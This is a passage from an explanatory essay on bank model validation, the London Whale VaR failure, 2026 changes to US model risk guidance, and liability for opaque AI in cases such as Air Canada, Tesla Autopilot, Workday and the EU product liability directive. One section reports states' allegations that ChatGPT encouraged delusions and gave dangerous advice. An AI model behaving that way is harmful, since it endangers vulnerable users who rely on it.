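6. After launch, the bank monitors the model and reviews it at least once a year, while internal auditors check that the validators are doing their job.

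Opacity causes the most trouble in the third step. Unlike a scorecard, a boosted-tree model has no list of points to question, so the validator has to change the inputs, one at a time and in combination, and see how the output changes. Comparing predictions with outcomes works equally well for both kinds of model.

The regulators did not forbid opaque models, and they accepted that a bank might have to rely on such tests when a vendor kept its code secret. But they treated complexity as a source of risk and wanted more rigorous validation for complex models. A bank that chose boosted trees should therefore have expected to spend more on validation, which gave it a modest incentive to choose models that people can read.

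The regulators also told banks to track how often staff overruled a model and how those decisions turned out, since frequent or successful overrides suggest that the model needs revision. A company that disciplines staff for departing from a prediction, as naviHealth reportedly did, loses this evidence.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The 2011 guidance centres on *effective challenge*, which means criticism of a model by competent, independent people with the power to have it changed. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), states that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

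The regulators wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model passed. They also suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations. This is a better incentive than a bonus for each fault found, though a bank still needs someone who can tell a good review from a bad one. Validators need to know the business as well as the mathematics. A validator who has never worked on lending may miss that a variable won't be available when a customer applies.

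Validators have influence if they can take their findings up the hierarchy and someone senior will act on them. The regulators thought control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. As evidence of influence, they suggested looking for cases in which the bank had changed a model because of validation. Such changes are harder to fake than an organisation chart. The employee who found the missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg was clearly competent, but he had no influence, and the firm kept using the faulty model.

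A bank can't rely on a model's users alone to challenge it. Users know the business and will often object to a model that hurts their results, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that they are less likely to object to an error in their favour. A trader who complains when a model overstates the risk of his positions may stay quiet when it understates that risk. Users may also take good results as evidence that a model is safe, although the invented lender could learn little from even ten years without a failure.

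### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office invested the bank's spare deposits. In early 2012 it held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The positions lost the bank about $6.2 billion.

JPMorgan limited its trading risk partly through *value at risk*, or VaR. The bank's version estimated the most a portfolio should lose on 95 days out of 100. In January 2012 the investment office's growing VaR pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Meanwhile, the investment office was waiting for approval of a new VaR model to replace one that its traders thought overstated their risk.

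The London analyst who developed the new model had never built a VaR model before and did not get enough support, according to the bank's internal report, which the consultant Henrico Dolfing (2024) quotes. The trader he worked for told him in an email on 23 January to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reproduces the email and the bank's finding that its validators, the Model Review Group, may have hurried their review as a result.

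The group approved the model at the end of January. The investment office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, and the bank was back under its limit.

The validators had done only limited back-testing and had not compared the new model's results with the old one's. They reasoned that the new model would be more accurate because it was more sophisticated. Running both models on the same portfolio would have shown how large the drop was, and someone could then have asked what caused it. The drop did not prove that anything was wrong, since the old model might have been too cautious.

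The validators noticed that staff calculated the VaR by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, and called the process error-prone. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the investment office would automate the calculation, but nobody checked whether it had. The OCC later called the implementation "shocking" and "absolutely unacceptable", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the US Senate's investigation.

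Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that an error in one of the spreadsheets' formulas lowered the VaR. To measure how far a rate had moved, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every movement that went through this formula looked half its true size. JPMorgan's investigators could not establish how many calculations the error had affected or when it first appeared, so it may explain only part of the fall in VaR.

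Anyone who opened the right cell and knew what the analyst intended could have seen this mistake. The model was hard to check because it ran through a series of spreadsheets filled in by hand, and the validators checked it less because it was sophisticated.

The regulators had issued guidance nine months earlier that covered most of what went wrong. It called for testing an adjusted model alongside the original, warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to error, and recommended deadlines for any temporary exception to validation. The bank had a validation department and a written standard, but its investigation found that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The traders objected to a model that made their risk look high but not to one that halved the estimate, which is how the regulators had predicted users would behave.

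It is unclear how much of the $6.2 billion loss the VaR model caused. The model's lower figure removed one reason to shrink the portfolio, and the traders roughly tripled its net size in the first three months of the year. But the office had other warnings. A different model put the potential loss at $6.3 billion, and a risk manager dismissed that figure as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey. Another risk measure reached about 270 percent of its limit, and the head of the office, Ina Drew, agreed to raise the limit. The office might have responded to an accurate VaR in the same way.

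JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012 and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, almost double what it had reported. Its shareholders bore the trading loss, about $1 billion in fines from US and British regulators, and a $150 million settlement with investors. According to ABF Journal (2013), the bank said Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility". The board cut his pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million. Drew resigned, and she and three others each gave up about two years' pay. US prosecutors charged two former employees with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017.

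The main cases against individuals concerned how they had valued the positions or what they had told regulators, not the approval of the VaR model. If the validators faced little risk of punishment for approving the model and immediate pressure not to delay it, they had a personal incentive to approve it even if they thought a failure was fairly likely.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is much shorter, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

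| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on theory and assumptions | Only complex ones, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| What counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, such as financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
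| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone |

The new, narrower definition of a model gives banks a small reason to prefer simple rules. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent missed payment, based only on a manager's judgement, that rule probably no longer counts as a model for regulators. A scorecard fitted to past loans probably still does, because it rests on statistics. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would also still count, although the faulty step was the kind of spreadsheet arithmetic that the new definition excludes when it stands alone.

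The focus on financial consequences matters more for customers. A validator who considers only the bank's finances counts customers' losses only as far as they cost the bank money through lawsuits, fines or lost business. If they cost it nothing, the validator would accept the invented lender's model up to the firm's own limit of 8 percent, rather than the 2.7 percent limit that takes customers into account. The 2011 definition did not mention customers either, but it was broad enough for a validator to raise harm to them as a model problem. Under the new definition, compliance staff have to raise it instead, since lending law still applies, including the duty to give refused applicants specific reasons.

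The regulators still want critics of a model to be expert, independent and influential enough to get it changed. They no longer mention paying validators for the quality of their work, and refer to incentives only as a possible conflict of interest, for example between model developers and validators. They add that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where validators sit in the organisation. That is true, but a validator whose bonus depends on the head of lending can no longer cite the regulators on how validators should be paid.

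The new guidance also makes it easier to defend an opaque model. Validators can still examine the theory behind a model's design, but the regulators accept that for some models "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank could use feature attributions as part of its evidence that boosted trees are sound. This is realistic, since no theory explains why a particular set of several hundred trees should predict default. But attributions can miss faults that a validator doesn't already suspect, as Adebayo and colleagues found with image models, so relying on them alone would be a considerable risk for a bank.

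A bank may also use a model before validation is complete if, for example, it has "an urgent business need". It should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people concerned and consider restricting its use. The 2011 guidance also allowed early use, but mainly when a lack of data or a similar obstacle made validation impossible. Urgency is a weaker reason, and the people who claim it are often those who want the model. JPMorgan's traders could have called their need urgent in January 2012, when the bank was over its limit.

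The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the regulators consider them novel and fast-changing. Banks must rely on their general risk management for these systems. The guidance still covers a lender's boosted trees but not a language model that reads loan applications, although the language model is much harder to understand.

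### How much can an examiner still object to?

The regulators now say that supervisors will not criticize failure to follow the guidance. In a footnote, they reserve the right to act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. A loss like JPMorgan's could well meet that standard, but a missing comparison between two models, found before any loss, might not.

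The OCC has also made it harder for examiners to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank must fix a problem. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC will issue one only when a practice meets a listed standard. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such limits, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight that AI requires.

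This could matter more to validators than any change in wording. Part of their influence came from the regulator, because a validator could tell the head of lending that examiners would object to an unchecked model. That threat is weaker now, so the validator has to persuade the head of lending that the model is bad for the bank.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap by introducing a framework to help OCC examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The framework is about ordinary AI in banks. Its title uses the government's term for the technology, which an executive order adopted that autumn.

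The OCC suggests ranking uses of AI by what could happen if they fail, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise them, rather than by their technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

This is a sensible way to use a validator's time. The harm from not understanding a model depends on what the model does, and few people need to know why a drafting assistant chose a particular phrase. Explainability is still among the factors a bank might weigh when it classifies a use, along with customer impact and whether the bank can reverse a decision, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). So an examiner may still ask about customers' losses, which April's definition of model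 risk no longer includes.

The law firm's summary also describes named executives and owners who are accountable for each use, and approvals at set stages of a system's life. If banks adopted this, a validator would know who had to accept or reject a finding, and that person could not blame a committee. But the framework lets the independence and frequency of checks vary with the use, and creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

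### Is the lighter approach better?

The OCC presented the April change as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and direct examiners towards the larger risks (OCC (2026)). If a three-month review of the invented lender's model finds nothing, the lender loses $500,000 by waiting. Validators who must review every minor spreadsheet each year also have less time for the model that sets loan prices. This affects small banks most, because they have few staff to spare.

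The old guidance was also a poor fit for language models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that regulators wrote it for conventional statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty that slowed even careful banks. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation.

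The same article criticises the regulators for removing a framework without replacing it. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, even though the regulators called it guidance. Banks had come to treat it as a rule. If examiners keep asking similar questions without a published standard, a bank may find it harder to know when it has done enough, and a cautious validator may ask for more than before.

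Regulators had begun raising AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that banking regulators were doing more to contain the risks. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are just as responsible for managing generative AI despite its exclusion. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners can manage with the tools they already have.

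State officials are moving towards more supervision of AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

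The London Whale partly supports both sides. The stricter guidance was in force and did not stop JPMorgan from approving a bad model, so replacing it may do less harm than critics fear. According to Senate investigators, the OCC was also told in January 2012 that the new model would sharply reduce the Chief Investment Office's VaR, and did not follow up. But the validators gave in to pressure from traders, and validators have less leverage against such pressure when the threat from examiners is weaker. The lighter approach seems right for low-stakes models and for banks whose own capital would absorb a failure. It is harder to defend for a model that could mostly hurt customers, because the bank has less reason of its own to check it.

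The federal regulators may still address generative AI. In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a public request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. There was no sign of it by early December. Until the regulators go further, a validator who wants to delay a bank's new AI agent has to rely on the bank's own policies and whatever support senior managers choose to give.

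## When do customers bear the cost, and does liability law send it back?

When a company's checks miss a fault, its customers may lose money or get hurt before anyone at the company notices. They can sue to make the company pay, but most never do. Those who sue may have to prove something about the model that even its developers can't explain.

### Why most losses stay where they fall

Many customers don't know that a model made the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one of them, a customer service job at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The judge accepted rejections in the middle of the night as a sign that software had made the decision. Mobley would not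 have had that evidence if the rejections had arrived during working hours.

Even a customer who suspects that a model made a mistake can seldom show it. A lender sends the same letter to an applicant it wrongly refused as to one who would have defaulted, and only the lender has the records an expert would need to compare the two.

Most customers also lose too little to justify hiring that expert. If the $100 million loss in the lending example were split evenly among 50,000 borrowers, each would lose $2,000. A lawyer who keeps a third of any award would earn about $670 from each case, far less than a statistician charges to examine a credit model. Borrowers can share the cost by suing as a group, but many American consumer contracts prevent this by requiring each dispute to go to private arbitration.

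The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose customers who find out that a model was involved bear half of the losses, 80 percent of them sue, and half of their claims succeed. Customers then recover 20 percent of their losses (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). The table uses the earlier formula for the firm's expected yearly result from the opaque model, 2 − 4s in millions of dollars, where s is the share of customers' losses that the firm pays.

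| Who finds out, and how many claims succeed | Share recovered | Firm's expected yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Half find out, half succeed | 20% | +$1.2 million |
| Half find out, three quarters succeed | 30% | +$0.8 million |
| All find out, half succeed | 40% | +$0.4 million |
| All find out, three quarters succeed | 60% | −$0.4 million |

The firm would switch from the opaque model if the law both required customers to be told about the model and made their claims easier to prove. With only one of these changes, the firm would still be better off with the opaque model. Customers also receive less than the firm pays. If the firm pays 60 percent of their losses and their lawyers keep a third of that payment, customers recover 40 percent.

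### What a customer has to prove

In a negligence claim, the customer has to prove that the company owed them reasonable care, that it failed to provide it, and that this failure caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages. In a product liability claim, the customer has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. American courts recognise defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

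Negligence and product liability claims don't suit the invented lender's borrowers. Courts in the United States and Britain seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and a lender that uses its own model isn't selling it to the borrower as a product. Borrowers would have better claims under contract, consumer protection or discrimination law. Negligence and product liability matter more when a model steers a car or controls a medical device, though American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

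Opacity makes fault harder to show. A customer's expert can't point to a wrong number in a boosted-tree model, so the expert usually has to find fault with the company's conduct, such as skipping a test or ignoring a warning.

In a design defect claim, the customer can propose an interpretable model as the reasonable alternative. Rudin's argument about accuracy could matter here, because the company has little defence for using an opaque model if an interpretable one would have performed just as well, as one nearly did in the cardiovascular screening study. The customer still has to show that the interpretable model would have avoided this particular harm. A company that needs a language model can answer that no interpretable alternative exists.

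Rerunning the model with corrected data can show whether an error caused a loan denial. The model gave the loan applicant from the beginning an 11 percent chance of default, and the cutoff was 7 percent. Suppose the lender had recorded the wrong card balance. If it entered the right one and the model then output 6 percent, the mistake caused the denial. This test doesn't require anyone to understand the model's trees, and it couldn't be run on a human loan officer. But the applicant needs the lender to keep the old version of the model and let an expert use it. The test is also less conclusive if the model learned something false from its training data, because correcting that means retraining the model, which will change it in other ways too.

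### Could anyone have foreseen the failure?

People are not usually negligent for failing to prevent harm that no reasonable person would have expected. A company could therefore argue that its model had done well in testing and that nobody could have predicted a failure that experts still can't explain.

Courts generally ask whether the company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In the British case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in and was severely burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. By the same reasoning, a lender can foresee that a credit model will misjudge some group of borrowers, even if the lender can't say which group or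 why.

A stronger reply is that the company was careless to use a model it did not understand. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average.

In the lending example, the $500,000 study would save customers an average of $2 million a year, so using the opaque model without the study is careless. After the study, returning to the interpretable model would save customers another $2 million a year but cost the firm $2.5 million a year, so keeping the opaque model is reasonable.

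That seems about right as a general rule. Doctors recommend paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because trials and long experience have shown its effects on patients. If using anything unexplained were careless in itself, companies would have to give up some models that do more good than harm. But a company can't reasonably skip affordable tests and then plead that it had no way of knowing the risks.

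Customers who prove that the lender was careless can still lose on causation. The study would have halved the chance of failure, so there is only a 50 percent chance that it would have prevented any particular failure. Customers usually have to show that it more likely than not would have done so. On these figures every customer falls just short of that standard, even though the study would have prevented half of all such failures.

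Courts sometimes let a jury infer a fault from the accident itself. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded. Judges apply such inferences with care. Another Florida panel ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors they could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise (Law360, *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*).

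Neither case involved AI, but this kind of inference could help someone whose self-driving car swerves into a wall on an empty road. It would do little for a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan, because the refusal doesn't look like a malfunction.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The customers who have won so far did not need to explain how a model worked. One of them, Jake Moffatt, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada then refused the refund because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

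Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. In February 2024, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

The chatbot's opacity did not affect the result. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but Moffatt didn't need any because he had a screenshot of the answer and could compare it with the policy. He could also afford to claim a few hundred dollars, because the tribunal handles small claims online and people normally appear without a lawyer. Few people who lose a similar amount because of a credit or hiring model have such clear evidence.

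### Tesla's Autopilot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

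Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the limit were three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, its total bill would fall from about $243 million to $172 million.

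The jury did not have to decide why Autopilot's software behaved as it did. The victims argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and failed to warn them properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. Both sides argued about design and marketing choices that people at Tesla had made and could explain.

Access to evidence mattered in the lawsuit. Tesla said it could not find some of the crash data, and an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. The data helped the victims show what the car had detected before the impact. If no record had survived, their case would have been weaker, even if the software had been simple.

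The verdict also differs from the outcome in Tempe, where only the person at the wheel was punished. This jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the company that designed the system, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant.

### Workday and the applicants it may never have scored

Opacity comes closest to being the deciding issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

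Workday first argued that discrimination law did not apply to it because it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination against those employers would fail unless they knew. Lin concluded that it seemed no one would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

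In Lin's hypothetical, the vendor knows about the harm and the employer makes the decision, so neither company would be responsible on its own. Her ruling gives vendors a reason to study their tools and may give them a small reason to sell simpler ones. Lin stressed that Workday's software allegedly did more than apply employers' own criteria "in a rote way", so a vendor whose tool only applies the employer's rules would have a better argument that it was not making hiring decisions.

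In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 did. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software during the relevant period.

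On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, and Workday says there is "no evidence" of this for most of the 15,000. Of the employers they applied to, 112 had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants describe the same rejections or silence from both. Workday also says the data contain no ages, so the applicants' expert could not analyse the effect of age. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

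These are one side's arguments, but they show how much an applicant can be unable to find out. Applicants have to learn whether a model was involved before they can ask how it works. If Lin breaks up the group, each applicant will have to sue alone, and few are likely to.

If the applicants get past this stage, opacity could start to hurt the companies instead. US discrimination law lets applicants challenge a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the disadvantage was unintended. Once they show the disadvantage, the defendant generally has to justify the practice, for instance by showing that it selects people who can do the job. That is hard to do convincingly when the practice relies on a score nobody can explain.

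Some states are removing legal defences for companies that use AI. In Connecticut, a law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### The states' suits against OpenAI

A state can sue when individual customers can't afford to. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped people towards suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work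 with the states on policy. None of these suits had reached trial by early December.

ChatGPT is extremely opaque, but the states' central accusation against OpenAI doesn't depend on that. The states can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew and with what ChatGPT wrote, much of which survives in chat records. Opacity may matter more to the remedy, because a court could order a company to stop its model from giving a certain kind of answer, and the company would have to do so without fully understanding why the model gives it.

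A state suit can also make a company pay without compensating the people harmed, because a court may order penalties that go to the state. More than a dozen private suits against OpenAI seek to hold it liable for particular harms. In those cases, the families may find it harder to prove what a troubled person would have done without the chatbot than to prove what the chatbot wrote.

### Europe's answer to the problem of proof

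From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make it easier to win a claim about a model that nobody can explain. They replace a law from 1985 and explicitly cover software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own brand. Free software developed outside any business is exempt.

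Manufacturers are liable without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to show carelessness. The person does normally have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A claim about an opaque model could go through these steps:

1. The injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. On request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
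3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company complies but the case is still too complex to prove, the injured person only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The court then presumes the rest.
5. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or malfunctioned obviously. As an example of a broken rule, the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives a product that lacks the legally required means to record its own operation. Machine learning is one of the listed reasons a case may be too complex to prove. The injured person doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its features make the claim hard to prove.

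Under ordinary liability rules, an injured person's case is harder to prove when nobody can explain the model. Once a court presumes a defect, the company has to show that the model was safe or that something else caused the harm, which is easier if the company understands its model.

The company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot use its own failure to look as a defence. A company might argue that no existing method could have found the fault in a large neural network. But testing can reveal a fault that nobody can explain, and the preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have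 to decide how to reconcile the defence with that statement.

Liability without fault also removes most of a company's reason to avoid keeping records of a danger. In the lending example, such a record could triple the firm's share of its customers' losses, but a manufacturer that is liable without fault owes the same amount whether or not it knew about the danger.

Several smaller changes help injured people too. A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes them. People no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, as they did under the old rules. They have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. This helps when a fault takes years to come to light, though the right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on sale.

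### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone, although a patient injured by a faulty device could claim lost earnings. A borrower who pays too much interest because of a faulty model therefore has no claim under it. The invented lender's borrowers would get nothing, and neither would Mobley if he lived in Europe.

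The same limit applies to AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. It also notes that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its agent.

The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. An update that substantially changes an older product can bring it under the new rules, as can continuous learning by an AI system. So a company that often retrains its model may lose the protection of the old law sooner than one that leaves its model unchanged.

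Each EU country also has to pass its own law by 9 December, and Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Its draft was open for comment until 12 November, and Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive, although courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

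National laws can also differ on defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Luxembourg made manufacturers liable for these under the 1985 rules, and countries may keep such provisions if they notify the European Commission in time. They can add new ones only for particular types of product and in the public interest. A company selling an opaque medical model could thus be liable for an undiscoverable defect in one country but not in another.

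The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people with claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. It could have helped people with financial losses or discrimination claims, where national law allowed them to sue.

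Interest in the withdrawn liability rules has revived as AI agents have begun to cause incidents. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and argues for a new approach. But the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about bringing such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. For now, a European wrongly refused a loan by a model has to rely on national law, discrimination and data protection rules, and whatever explanation the lender must give.

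## Do explanation duties produce understandable models or only paperwork?

Lenders in the United States and the European Union must give rejected applicants some explanation. Few of those applicants will ever sue, so this duty may be the main reason a lender looks at its model from the customer's side. It has pushed some companies towards models that are easier to understand. Others have kept an opaque model and added software that generates reasons after the decision, which the law mostly allows.

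### What a US lender has to tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. O'Shaughnessy describes two purposes of this requirement, which are to help applicants correct errors or improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination, since lenders may be less inclined to discriminate if they know they will have to explain their decisions.

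Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for denying credit. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of internal standards is not enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rule, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

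The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. A notice can therefore be accurate and legally complete and still leave the applicant with no idea what to change.

### One refusal, three calculations

The bureau accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons in a scorecard. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. That average can cover all applicants or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

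The scorecard from the beginning takes off 40 points for a missed payment and 60 for a high card balance. Our applicant lost points for both and scored 500, below the pass mark of 560. If half of all applicants have a high card balance and a tenth have missed a payment, the average applicant loses 30 points for the balance and 4 for missed payments. Our applicant is 30 points below average on the balance and 36 below on the missed payment, so the missed payment ranks first.

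The result changes if the lender compares our applicant with people who only just passed. On this scorecard, everyone with exactly 560 points has missed a payment but doesn't have a high balance. Our applicant has also missed a payment but scores 60 points lower on the balance, so the balance becomes the only reason.

A lender that uses boosted trees has no points to compare, so it will probably use an attribution. The Shapley values worked out earlier were 3.5 percentage points for the balance and 2.5 for the missed payment.

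| Model and comparison | Card balance | Missed payment | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, all applicants | 30 points below | 36 points below | Missed payment |
| Scorecard, applicants who just passed | 60 points below | Level | Card balance |
| Boosted trees, average applicant | 3.5 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points | Card balance |

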